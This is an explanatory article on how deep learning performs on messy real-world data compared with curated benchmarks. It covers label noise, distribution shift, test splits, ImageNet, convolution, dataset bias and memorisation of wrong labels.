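# Deep learning on messy real-world data and on curated benchmarks

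## Clean data, messy data and how performance is measured

Deep learning is the family of machine-learning methods behind most current systems that recognise images, transcribe speech and produce text. Its rise began around 2012 with photographs, on curated benchmarks, which are public datasets that people have selected, cleaned and labelled so that everyone can compare models on the same test. Data from hospitals, banks and shops is messier, with blank cells, mistyped entries and customers whose habits change. How much of the success on benchmarks carries over to such data has been disputed ever since. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a 2025 workshop talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, gives the practitioners' view. Image classification often looks largely solved on benchmarks, but the same solutions frequently fail in industry, especially in fields such as content moderation, where new unusual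 cases keep appearing.

### Training and testing a network

A deep neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. Its input is a list of numbers. For example, a colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels becomes 120,000 numbers, which give the brightness of red, green and blue at each pixel. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by adjustable numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the output to the next layer. The network is called "deep" because it has many layers. The last layer produces the answer, such as a score for "cat" and a score for "dog".

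A network's adjustable numbers, or parameters, start at random values, so its first answers are worthless. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) compares parameters to knobs. A training program takes some examples with their correct answers, or labels, and computes a loss, which measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. It then works out which way to turn each knob to lower the loss, and turns each one slightly in that direction. A training run repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, on new batches of examples.

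A large network can get every training example right by memorising it, so perfect training accuracy is no evidence that it will do well on new examples. Researchers therefore hold back part of the data as a test set and measure accuracy there. *Dive into Deep Learning* likens the training set to practice exams and the test set to the final. The size of the test set limits the precision of the measurement. With $n$ test examples, the standard error of the measured accuracy is at most $\sqrt{0.25/n}$, so measuring accuracy to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 10,000 examples, the size of many popular test sets. A stricter bound, valid for finite samples, raises the figure to about 15,000. The textbook remarks that thousands of papers a year nonetheless present improvements of 0.01 or less as important. The calculation also assumes that nobody used the test set to choose the model.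 If twenty models are compared on the same test set, the best one may lead only by chance.

Even a large, untouched test set measures performance reliably only if its labels are correct and its examples resemble the cases the model will be used on. Benchmark curators work hard to meet both conditions, but either can fail outside benchmarks.

### Two meanings of "structured"

In industry, "structured data" means tables. The US standards institute NIST, in a 2019 volume of definitions, reserves the term for data with a predefined data model or organisation, and it counts images, videos and web pages as unstructured. Vendors use the term the same way; AWS's *Structured data* lists text documents, audio, video and images as examples of unstructured data. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) also uses these terms, but adds a distinction that matters more for learning, which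 is whether all the values measure the same thing. Every value in a greyscale image is the intensity of a point, while a table may put an age next to a job title. Neural networks usually excel on the uniform inputs, so deep learning is strongest on data that industry calls unstructured.

Machine-learning researchers also use the word in nearly the opposite way. *Dive into Deep Learning* says that images have "rich structure" because nearby pixels are typically related and an object looks much the same wherever it appears in the picture. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, 2026) also refers to the "structural properties" of natural images, which image networks have built into their design. For a table, the textbook assumes nothing about how the columns interact. Rearranging the columns of a table of house sales loses nothing, but a person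 can no longer recognize what a photograph shows once its pixels are rearranged.

Microsoft's *The myth of unstructured data*, an undated post for database specialists, argues for dropping the word "unstructured" because tables have simple structure and images, audio and text have complex structure. That seems right, and the word is easy to avoid. From here on, "structure" means regularities inside the data, such as the relation between neighbouring pixels, and "tabular data" means data in rows and columns.

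### Six problems in real-world data

"Real-world data" is a loose term for at least six problems with different causes. A method that handles one of them well may fail on another.

Label noise means incorrect labels on undamaged inputs, as when someone sorting holiday pictures tags a husky as a wolf. Such an error teaches the network something false if it is in the training set and makes the measured performance inaccurate if it is in the test set. Researchers later found label errors in well-known benchmarks. In input corruption, the label is correct but the input is damaged, as when a smudged lens blurs the husky or a clerk types 30,000 square feet for a house of 3,000.

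Missing values are the most common problem in tables. *The effects of mismatched train and test data cleaning pipelines* (Nevin, Lees and Groth, 2025) uses two real datasets. At least one value was missing from 7.4% of the 32,561 rows in a US census dataset and from 20.7% of 33,145 Airbnb listings. A standard repair is to fill each gap with the average of its column. This does little harm when the gaps are random, but often they are not. The pattern of missing values, or missingness, can itself be informative. For example, a blank under "year the garage was built" may mean that the house has no garage, and filling in an average year erases that fact.

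Heterogeneous columns differ in type, unit and scale. *Dive into Deep Learning* uses a table of house sales from Ames, Iowa, as an exercise. The year of construction is a whole number, the roof type is a category and other columns hold decimals. A network needs numerical inputs, preferably on similar scales, so the textbook rescales every numerical column to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and gives each category its own yes-or-no column. This increases the number of columns from 79 to 331, with only 1,460 houses to train on.

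Much of that preparation is unnecessary for gradient-boosted trees, the main alternative to neural networks on tables. A decision tree is a branching series of simple tests, such as "built before 1950?" and then "more than three bedrooms?", with a predicted price at the end of each branch. Each test uses one column, so the columns don't need a common unit. One small tree predicts poorly, so boosting adds many together. Suppose the first tree predicts \$180,000 for a house that sold for \$200,000. The training program fits a second tree to the first tree's errors, \$20,000 for this house, and adds a fraction of the second tree's output to the prediction. If the second tree predicts this error exactly and the fraction is a tenth, the prediction rises to \$182,000, leaving an error of \$18,000 for later trees to reduce. In symbols, $F_m(x) = F_{m-1}(x) + \eta\,h_m(x)$, where $F_m$ is the prediction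 after $m$ trees, $h_m$ is the newest tree and $\eta$ is the fraction. *Tabular Data* (2021) describes this method as dominant on tables throughout the preceding decade. It lists missing values, mixed column types and the lack of anything like neighbouring pixels among the things that made tables hard for neural networks.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets later. For example, a shop's recommendation system may work well all winter but keep suggesting Santa hats in spring. *Dive into Deep Learning* distinguishes several forms. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs has to sort cartoons. In label shift, the mix of labels changes, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. In concept shift,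 the meaning of the label changes. The textbook's example is the name for a soft drink, which varies across the United States. No method can handle shift in general. If everyone agreed overnight to call cats "dogs" and dogs "cats", the pictures would not change, but a classifier that had labeled them all correctly would now be wrong about every one.

Weak signal is a shortage of information in the inputs. A bank that knows only its customers' ages and postcodes will predict badly which of them will lose their jobs next year, whatever model it uses. The error that remains even with the best possible predictor is called the irreducible error. If 30% of borrowers with identical recorded details default, the best rule predicts "no default" for all of them and is wrong 30% of the time. A deeper network cannot improve on this, because nothing in the data distinguishes the borrowers who default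 from the rest.

*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) divides expected squared error into an irreducible part that depends only on the task and a learning error that depends on both the task and the method. In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) object to treating the irreducible part as fixed, because it always depends on the information available. Suppose adding a column for income splits the borrowers into three quarters who default 10% of the time and one quarter who default 90% of the time. Overall, 30% still default, but the best rule is now wrong only 10% of the time. The two papers are compatible as long as the list of inputs counts as part of the task. The caution is still useful in practice, because a poor score could come from a weak method or from uninformative columns.

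### Choosing the test examples

Whether a test exposes distribution shift depends on how the researcher divides the data. The default is a random split, which assigns each row to the training or test set by chance. This suits i.i.d. data, meaning examples drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. *Beyond IID* (2026), the paper behind the 142-table benchmark BeyondArena, uses two imaginary analysts to explain why the right split depends on how the model will be used and cannot be determined from the data alone.

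Alice and Bob have the same table of card transactions. Alice wants to find past frauds for investigators to follow up. The transactions she has to judge come from the same historical pool as the ones with known answers, so a random split matches her task, even though the transactions are not strictly independent. Bob wants to block new frauds as they happen, so he needs a temporal split, in which every test transaction is later than all the training data. With a random split, his model could train on frauds from March and be tested on transactions from February. His performance estimate would then be too high, because the model won't have later data to learn from when it is deployed. For Alice, a temporal split would make the model look worse than it is.

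A grouped split keeps all rows from one source together, in either the training set or the test set. It suits models that will be used on customers, hospitals or countries absent from their training data. Without it, a model can score well by recognising a customer it saw in training. The choice of split affects models' rankings as well as their scores. *Beyond IID* found that switching to an unsuitable random split drastically reordered the models on two grouped tables.

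Some faults arise when data are collected, and no way of splitting the data into training and test sets will reveal them. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives a first-hand account of a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The start-up had samples from patients, and it collected its healthy samples from students on a university campus. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, and it would have done equally well on held-out samples from the same groups. To find out whether the test detected the disease, the start-up needed blood from healthy older men.

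Data cleaning also affects how performance is measured. Nevin and colleagues cleaned the training and test portions of their census and Airbnb tables separately, in many different ways, and fitted more than 6,000 models. How they cleaned the test data could affect the score far more than how they cleaned the training data, and could change which type of model scored best. The study covered only two tables and three tree-based methods, so its findings may not hold generally. But if a team deletes incomplete rows from its test set, it measures performance only on complete rows, even though its customers will keep leaving fields blank.

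### Choosing the score

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is misleading when one answer is rare. If 10 transactions in 1,000 are fraudulent, a program that approves everything is 99% accurate but catches no fraud. For yes-or-no tasks, researchers therefore often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose two frauds score 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest payments score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The fraud has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does the program that approves everything. *Beyond IID* uses AUC because it does not depend on the threshold for raising an alarm. However, AUC reflects only the order of the scores. If the scores are accurate probabilities, halving them all makes them inaccurate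 but leaves the AUC unchanged.

Neither measure protects against wrong labels in the test set. Take a yes-or-no task and a model whose true accuracy is 0.95, and let 6% of the test labels be wrong, independently of the model's own errors. The model earns a mark when it is right and the label is right, and also when both are wrong, because on a yes-or-no task two wrong answers agree. Its measured accuracy is

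$$0.95 \times 0.94 + 0.05 \times 0.06 = 0.896.$$

The model appears to make more than twice as many errors as it really does. A perfect model would score 0.94. A larger test set would reduce the random error of the estimate but not this distortion.

If the mistakes are independent, the better of two models still scores higher on average, but each point of true accuracy adds only 0.88 of a point to the measured score. Independence is an optimistic assumption, however, because people mislabel ambiguous pictures and models get the same ones wrong. If all of the model's errors fell on wrongly labelled examples, it would disagree with the labels on only 1% of the test set and score 0.99, five points above a perfect model. If none of them did, it would score 0.89, even though its true accuracy and the share of wrong labels were the same.

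## From 2012: why deep networks succeed on images

In 2012 a deep network won by a wide margin in the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in naming the objects in photographs. It succeeded partly because of how the organisers had prepared the photographs, and partly because photographs have regularities that many other kinds of data lack.

### Building ImageNet

ImageNet is a database of photographs sorted by what they show. Its makers took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words with the same meaning and arranges the groups from general to specific. For each category, they searched several image search engines in several languages. The results included many wrong pictures, so they paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to vote on whether each picture showed the category. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*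 (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the database held 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories by August 2014.

The contest used only part of ImageNet. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns against confusing that part with the full dataset, because "ImageNet" in a results table usually means the contest's 1,000 categories. The organisers removed obscure categories and made sure that no category contained another, so that "dog" and "husky" could not both be right. Each picture had one label, and most pictures showed one prominent object. For the test set, they collected new pictures, labelled them in much the same way and kept the labels secret.

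This procedure removed most of the problems of real-world data before training began. Voting removed most of the wrong labels, though later audits found many that remained. It also dealt with weak signal, because a picture was included only if people could recognise the category from the picture alone. The input therefore almost always determined the answer, which is far from true of a bank's table of borrowers. There were no missing values or mixed units, since every input was a full grid of brightness values. There was little distribution shift, because the training and test pictures came from similar searches and votes.

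Tiny Images, an uncurated alternative, contained 80 million thumbnails that also came from searching the web for WordNet's terms, but nobody checked the results. Russakovsky and colleagues considered it less suitable for evaluating algorithms because of its many errors.

The remaining task was still hard, because a husky can be near or far, lying down or running, in snow or on a sofa, and the program has to tell it from 999 other categories. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained a network, now known as AlexNet, on 1.2 million of the pictures. It had 60 million parameters, in five convolutional layers followed by three dense ones. The contest allowed five guesses per picture and counted an error only if all five were wrong. A variant of AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3% in 2012, against 26.2% for the runner-up.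 With a single guess, AlexNet was wrong on 37.5% of the 2010 contest's pictures. By 2021 the best single-guess error on ImageNet was about 11%, according to results listed in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021).

### Why convolution suits photographs

AlexNet's convolutional layers use assumptions about images to need far fewer weights than dense layers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Every unit in a dense layer takes input from all of them, so a layer of 1,000 units needs about 150 million weights.

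However, nearby pixels are much more closely related than distant ones, so a unit in a convolutional layer takes input only from a small patch. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels, for example, with three colour values per pixel, gives the unit 27 numbers, enough to detect a short edge or a change of colour.

The same edge can also appear anywhere in the picture, so the layer applies the same 27 weights at every position instead of learning separate weights for each. This set of shared weights is called a filter, and its output is a map of where its pattern occurs in the picture. A layer with 64 filters has 64 × 27 = 1,728 weights.

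The comparison between 150 million and 1,728 weights understates the difference, because the dense layer has only 1,000 outputs, while the 64 filters, applied at every pixel, have 3.2 million. A dense layer with that many outputs would need about 483 billion weights. Restricting each unit to its own patch (locality) reduces this to about 87 million, and using the same weights everywhere (weight sharing) reduces it to 1,728.

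Objects are also made of parts, which a deep network can detect in stages. A unit in the second layer takes input from a 3 by 3 block of first-layer outputs, and so indirectly from 5 by 5 pixels. A third-layer unit covers 7 by 7 pixels. Early layers can detect edges, later ones can combine edges into an eye or an ear, and still later ones can combine those into a face. Training produces these detectors, without anyone programming them, because they lower the loss.

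If someone scrambled the pixels of every picture in the same way, a dense network would learn just as well as before, but a convolutional network would lose its advantage. For the same reason, convolution helps little on tables.

### The curse of dimensionality

A small number of weights does not by itself explain why a million pictures are enough to learn from. The simplest way to learn from examples is to give a new picture the label of the most similar training picture, which works if that training picture is close. Halving the typical gap between examples takes twice as many examples on a line, four times as many on a surface, and $2^d$ times as many in $d$ dimensions. This exponential growth is called the curse of dimensionality. With 150,528 dimensions, no conceivable dataset would be large enough to halve the gap.

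One reply is that photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Pixels chosen at random look like static on a television, never like a dog. The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of variables needed to describe the variation it actually contains, and Pope and colleagues estimated it from the distances between pictures. The estimate $\hat d$ at a given picture uses its $k$ nearest neighbours. If $r_j$ is the distance to the $j$-th nearest, then

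$$\frac{1}{\hat d} = \frac{\ln(r_k/r_1) + \ln(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \ln(r_k/r_{k-1})}{k-1}.$$

In a high-dimensional space, the tenth-nearest neighbour is hardly farther away than the nearest, so the logarithms are close to zero and the estimate is large. Combining the estimates over many pictures gave ImageNet an intrinsic dimension between 26 and 43, depending on $k$.

To check the method, the researchers used an image generator controlled by 128 numbers. When they froze all but ten of these numbers, the pictures could vary in at most ten dimensions, and the estimates for one breed of dog came out at about ten. With more numbers free, the estimates levelled off near 32, even when all 128 were free. Either the generator's pictures vary in fewer than 128 dimensions, or the method underestimates high dimensions, in which case ImageNet's true figure could be well above 43. Estimates also depend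 on the method used. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes, four methods gave figures from 7 to 96. Even 96 is a small fraction of the 3,072 numbers in each picture.

The effect on learning is clearer than the exact figures. Pope and colleagues trained networks to tell two breeds of dog apart in generated pictures. The more numbers they let vary when generating the pictures, the more training pictures a network needed to reach a given error. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side made almost no difference. The team also added random noise to CIFAR-10. The highest noise level raised the estimated dimension from 13 to 136, and networks generally needed more training pictures for noisier versions. Corrupted inputs can therefore increase the number of training pictures needed even when every label is right.

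Low dimension reduces the number of pictures needed, but not by enough. Halving the gap between examples still takes 67 million times as many pictures at 26 dimensions, and almost nine trillion times as many at 43. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) add in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* that simpler methods can also exploit low dimension, so it cannot explain why deep networks do so much better than those methods.

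### Functions made of small parts

The mathematician Hrushikesh Mhaskar and the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio proposed a different reply, which concerns the rule that connects pictures to labels. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, consider functions built up from smaller functions, as in this example with eight inputs:

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= g_1(x_1,x_2), & u_2 &= g_2(x_3,x_4), & u_3 &= g_3(x_5,x_6), & u_4 &= g_4(x_7,x_8),\\
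v_1 &= g_5(u_1,u_2), & v_2 &= g_6(u_3,u_4), & f &= g_7(v_1,v_2).
\end{aligned}$$

The whole function depends on eight variables, but each part depends on only two. Suppose a network has to approximate such a function to within an error of $\varepsilon$ everywhere. Let $n$ be the number of inputs and $m$ the smoothness, meaning roughly how many times the parts can be differentiated. The number of units that suffices is

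$$N_{\text{shallow}} = O\big(\varepsilon^{-n/m}\big), \qquad N_{\text{deep}} = O\big((n-1)\,\varepsilon^{-2/m}\big).$$

The first bound is for a shallow network, which has a single hidden layer, and the second is for a deep network whose connections follow the structure of the function. The proof of the second is short. There are $n-1$ parts, and each is a two-variable problem that takes about $\varepsilon^{-2/m}$ units. Because the parts are smooth, small errors in the lower ones cause only small errors higher up. The number of inputs has moved from the exponent to a multiplier. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $m = 2$ and the constants left out, the bounds come to:

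| Inputs | Shallow network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10,000 | 70 |
| 16 | 100 million | 150 |
| 64 | 10³² | 630 |

The shallow bound is the best possible if nothing is known about a function except its smoothness, but this doesn't mean that every function made of parts is hard for a shallow network. Depth does not help with addition, for example, though mathematicians have proved that shallow networks need exponentially many units for some particular functions. A larger gap in the argument is that the theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that gradient descent will find them or how many examples it would need. Nor has anyone proved that "this picture shows a husky" is the kind of function the theorem covers. The case for that is an analogy with the way objects consist of parts and sentences of words.

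Poggio and colleagues argue that the exponential advantage comes from locality, and that weight sharing helps less. This is correct, and so is the weight count above, where sharing saved more than locality did. Sharing divides the number of weights by the number of positions in the picture, which is a large but fixed factor, whereas locality keeps the number of inputs out of the exponent. On CIFAR-10, Poggio and colleagues trained two five-layer convolutional networks, one with shared weights and one with separate weights at each position. Both did clearly better than dense networks of two and five layers.

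### How many examples a deep network needs

To address the question that the approximation bounds leave open, Cagnetta and colleagues invented an artificial task, the random hierarchy model, in which they could count the training examples a network needs. Each class can take the form of any of $m$ interchangeable groups of $s$ features. Each feature can in turn take the form of any of $m$ interchangeable groups of $s$ simpler features, and so on down $L$ levels. Similarly, a portrait could consist of several combinations of face and background, and a face of several combinations of eyes and mouth. The researchers drew the rules at random, generated inputs of $d = s^L$ symbols and trained networks to name the class.

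With $n_c$ classes, deep networks needed about

$$P^* \simeq n_c\, m^L$$

examples. Take groups of two, eight classes, eight possible symbols at each level and eight interchangeable groups for each. With three levels an input has 8 symbols. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, and the formula gives 4,096 training examples. With four levels an input has 16 symbols and there are 281 trillion possible inputs, but 32,768 examples are enough. Networks with a single hidden layer, which the team tested on two-level tasks, needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs.

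The deep networks succeeded by learning which groups were interchangeable. Two groups that stand for the same feature occur with each class equally often, so a network can learn to treat them alike once it has enough examples to tell this pattern from chance. The number of examples needed for this matched $P^*$. Once networks were trained on about that many examples, swapping one group for an equivalent one no longer affected their second layer's output.

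Deep dense networks also learned the task from a manageable number of examples, so convolution was not essential. Deep networks that were prevented from learning new features during training failed, even when their connections matched the task exactly. In this model, then, depth and learned features overcome the curse of dimensionality. On CIFAR-10 the dense networks did worse than the convolutional ones, which suggests that building in locality still helps with real pictures and limited data.

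The artificial task is also cleaner than any photograph collection, because it has no wrong labels and every group of features has exactly one meaning. Wrong labels would weaken the statistical patterns that the networks rely on, so the networks should need more examples to learn a messier version.

### Built-in assumptions or more data

Since about 2020, vision transformers have been strong rivals to convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and learns from the data which patches should influence which, however far apart they are, so it has a much weaker built-in preference for nearby pixels than a convolutional network. Given enough training pictures, transformers match convolutional networks, and convolutional networks are now usually judged against them. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, chose the convolutional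 network ConvNeXt for their experiments because they considered it the only network that strictly treats all positions alike and rivals transformers.

This weakens the case for convolution more than the case for depth. A transformer also has many layers, so it can combine parts into wholes. It still builds in some assumptions about pictures, since each patch keeps neighbouring pixels together and the same weights process every patch. But transformers show that a network can learn locality from data without the designer supplying it, and the practical question is how much data that takes.

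The November 2026 study by Hölzl and colleagues gives an estimate for a different assumption, that a pattern may appear at any quarter-turn. They built a version of ConvNeXt that is equivariant to quarter-turns, meaning that turning the picture rearranges the network's internal features in a fixed way without losing information. It has a sixth as many parameters as the ordinary version. They trained both on nine datasets with 3,300 to 262,000 training pictures each, once from random weights and once after pretraining on ImageNet. The table gives the equivariant network's lead in accuracy, in percentage points, starting with the smallest dataset.

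| Dataset | Content | Lead from random weights | Lead after pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets | cat and dog breeds | +15.2 | −1.4 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | aircraft models | +27.9 | −4.1 |
| Office-Home | everyday objects | +11.1 | −1.3 |
| Caltech-256 | objects | +13.1 | −2.2 |
| SUN397 | scenes | +2.7 | −4.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | small pictures of objects and animals | +7.6 | −7.5 |
| MINC-2500 | materials | +3.4 | −3.4 |
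| Food-101 | dishes | +9.5 | −1.2 |
| PCam | tissue slides | +1.8 | −0.4 |

When training started from random weights, the built-in assumption helped on every dataset, by 10.3 points on average. The lead shrank by about 9.7 points for each tenfold increase in training pictures, and the fitted line reaches zero at about 267,000 pictures. After pretraining, the ordinary network was ahead on all nine datasets. Pretraining made a bigger difference than the assumption did. On Oxford Pets, pretraining raised the ordinary network from 56% to 96%, while the equivariant network reached 71% without pretraining.

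The break-even point is a rough estimate, because it comes from a line through nine scattered points and lies just beyond the largest dataset. The researchers repeated the comparison with a pair of transformers and found a similar average lead of 10.5 points. That lead declined less steeply with dataset size, and the decline was statistically significant only when they left out the aircraft data. The study did not test the assumption that matters most for AlexNet, because both versions of ConvNeXt already apply the same filters at every position. It is still plausible that other assumptions about pictures also substitute for data and help most when data is scarce.

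More puzzlingly, the assumption helped least on tissue slides, which have no natural way up, and most on aircraft, which are nearly always upright in photographs. The tissue dataset was also the largest of the nine, which may explain the small lead there, but the researchers found no correlation between rotational symmetry and benefit across all nine datasets. Training the ordinary network on randomly rotated copies of the pictures, a common way of teaching it the same assumption, lowered its accuracy by 7.7 points on average. It is therefore not fully clear why equivariance works so well on small datasets.

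### Telling datasets apart

Torralba and Efros (2011) warned about bias in image benchmarks before AlexNet, in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*. They took 1,000 pictures from each of twelve well-known datasets and trained simple classifiers to identify which dataset a picture came from. If every dataset were a fair sample of the visual world, the classifiers would do no better than guessing, which gives 8%. The best one scored 39%.

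The datasets were built for different purposes, and some had more city streets while others had more single objects. But even when the researchers used only cars cropped from the images in five datasets, a classifier identified which dataset a car came from 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 had many cars seen from the side, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

Because of these habits, programs trained on one dataset often did worse on others. Torralba and Efros used the hand-designed features of the time to train programs to find pictures containing cars. The programs averaged 53.4 out of 100 on pictures from the dataset they were trained on and 27.5 on pictures from other datasets. For programs trained on ImageNet, the score fell from 57.4 to 34.4. When the task was to find people instead, programs trained on ImageNet did better on the other datasets than on ImageNet,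 mainly because two of those datasets were very easy.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with modern networks and three much larger collections of web pictures, YFCC, CC and DataComp. Random guessing is right 33.3% of the time. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. A modern network scored 84.7%, and even AlexNet's design reached 77.8%. As a control, Liu and He drew three random samples from a single collection, and a network trained to tell them apart did no better than chance on new pictures.

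To test whether the network was using technical traces, such as those left by image compression, the researchers damaged the pictures. The network still scored 78.1% after heavy blurring, so they concluded that it had learned something about the pictures' content.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, blame a trace that survives such damage. Pictures in the three collections typically differ in size, and resizing them to 224 by 224 pixels leaves faint marks that depend on the original size. They generated meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, and three networks assigned between 75% and 83% of them to DataComp. Resizing every picture twice to blur these marks lowered the networks' scores on real pictures from about 85% to about 70%.

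To measure differences in content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou sorted the pictures into three clusters using features from DINOv2, a network trained to ignore changes of scale and cropping. When the clusters were matched to the collections as well as possible, 46.95% of the pictures fell in the right collection. They conclude that the collections differ little in content, but this probably goes too far. Clustering finds the largest differences among pictures, such as between animals and buildings, and can miss a smaller one that separates the collections. A simple classifier trained on the same features scored 66.9%, although traces of size left in the features may have helped it. The collections do differ in content, but by less than the 84.7% figure implies.

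The marks matter even though they have nothing to do with content, because image size can easily become a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails elsewhere. If a shop's pictures of shoes all came from one supplier as small thumbnails, a network could learn to recognise enlarged thumbnails instead of shoes. It would still score well on a test set drawn from the same files.

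## From 2016: training and testing on wrong labels

Deep networks learn from regularities in photographs, but they can also fit data that have none. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave every training picture in CIFAR-10 a random label, so one dog might be labeled a truck and the next a frog. A convolutional network with 1.6 million parameters still learned all 50,000 labels. It scored 9.8% on the test set, about the same as guessing among ten classes. The same network scored 85.8% after training on the correct labels.

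Fitting the random labels took only slightly longer than fitting the correct ones. A larger network learned 95.2% of a million random labels on ImageNet. Networks reached perfect training accuracy on CIFAR-10 even when the researchers replaced the pictures with random noise.

These results undermined the standard explanation that models do well on new examples because they are too limited to fit arbitrary labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that even a network with one hidden layer can fit any labelling of $n$ examples, each made of $d$ numbers, if it has $2n+d$ parameters, which is 103,072 for CIFAR-10. Precautions against memorising, such as penalising large weights and training on randomly cropped pictures, did not explain the good test results either, because accuracy was 85.8% without them and about 89% with them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle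 that a perfect fit does so little harm.

### Patterns first, exceptions later

The order in which a network learns its examples offers some protection against wrong labels. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a dense network 100 times, each time from a different random starting point and for only one pass through the data. With real data, the network got many examples right in nearly every run and many others wrong in nearly every run. With random inputs, all examples were about equally hard. The network was therefore starting with patterns that many real examples share, rather than memorising the examples one at a time.

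A likely reason is that gradient descent adds up the corrections from different examples. Suppose that 90 of 100 similar dog pictures have the label "dog" and the other ten have various wrong labels. The 90 correct labels push the weights in roughly the same direction, while the ten wrong ones push in different directions and partly cancel out. The network soon classifies all 100 as dogs. Once the loss on the 90 is small, the other ten account for most of the remaining loss, and the network memorises them with further training.

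Early stopping takes advantage of the interval in between. The developer holds back some examples as a validation set, measures accuracy on it after every epoch and keeps the weights from the epoch with the highest accuracy. The validation labels can be noisy too, since random errors lower every epoch's score in much the same way. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on pictures of nine tissue types after randomising half of the labels. Test accuracy was 52.3% at the end of ordinary training and 93.0% at the epoch with the best score on a noisy validation set.

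Arpit and colleagues also found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, can hinder memorisation without hurting performance on real data. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues, 2025) examined which parts of a network label noise harms. In large networks trained with moderate label noise, the hidden layers' features were almost as informative as after training on clean labels, and most of the harm was in the last layer. After training on completely random labels, however, the hidden layers' features were less informative than random, untrained ones.

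### Why random errors do little harm

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added 100 randomly labelled examples for every clean one in MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. Networks trained on this data still reached over 90% accuracy.

A short calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose a share $e$ of the labels is replaced by labels drawn at random from all $k$ classes. The right class keeps the labels that nobody replaced and gets its share of the random ones, so

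$$P(\text{right label}) = 1 - e + \frac{e}{k}, \qquad P(\text{each wrong label}) = \frac{e}{k}.$$

With $k = 10$ and $e = 0.8$, the right label has a probability of 0.28 and each wrong one has a probability of 0.08. Although 72% of the labels are wrong, the right one is still the most common by far. A network that learns these probabilities and predicts the most likely class will be correct.

The right label's lead is $1-e$, which is positive unless every label is random. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) likewise proved, in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, that with unlimited data, suitable networks become as accurate as the best possible classifier if the share of wrong labels is below $(k-1)/k$ for $k$ classes, or 90% for ten.

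A network trained on noisy labels needs more data. In the MNIST experiment, out of 101 pictures of a three, on average 11 would be labeled "three" and 10 would be labeled as each of the other digits. At this noise level, it takes about 8,500 similar pictures for the right label to lead a given wrong one by two standard deviations, compared with about 32 when $e = 0.8$. Rolnick and colleagues likewise found that the dataset had to grow as the correct labels became more diluted.

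The argument fails when the errors are systematic. If a dataset has ten equally common classes, and the labellers call 60% of huskies wolves but make no other mistakes, only 6% of all labels are wrong. But a picture of a husky has the label "wolf" with probability 0.6 and "husky" with probability 0.4, so a network that learns these probabilities and picks the likelier label will call every husky a wolf. More data labelled in the same way makes that outcome more likely.

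Even if most pictures of huskies have the right label, most pictures of a particular kind may not. Suppose the labellers call 40% of huskies wolves, half of the huskies are standing in snow, and all the mistakes are in that half. Then 80% of the huskies in snow have the wrong label, and the network will learn to call them wolves. Researchers call this instance-dependent noise, because the chance of an error depends on the individual picture as well as its class.

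Rolnick and colleagues report that their networks also tolerated label errors biased towards easily confused classes. This is consistent with the calculation, provided the right label is still the most common one for each kind of picture.

### Errors from web searches

To compare random errors with real ones, a Google team collected pictures by searching the web for class names such as "ladybug". Three to five people checked each of the roughly 213,000 pictures. The team replaced up to 80% of the pictures in two clean datasets with wrong search results. Jiang and Yang (2020), in *Understanding Deep Learning on Controlled Noisy Labels*, describe three differences between this web noise and random noise. Wrong search results tend to resemble the right ones, some pictures are more likely to be mislabeled than others (a Honda Civic looks more like a Honda Accord from the side than from the front),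 and many wrong results show something outside the dataset's classes, such as a fly among the ladybugs.

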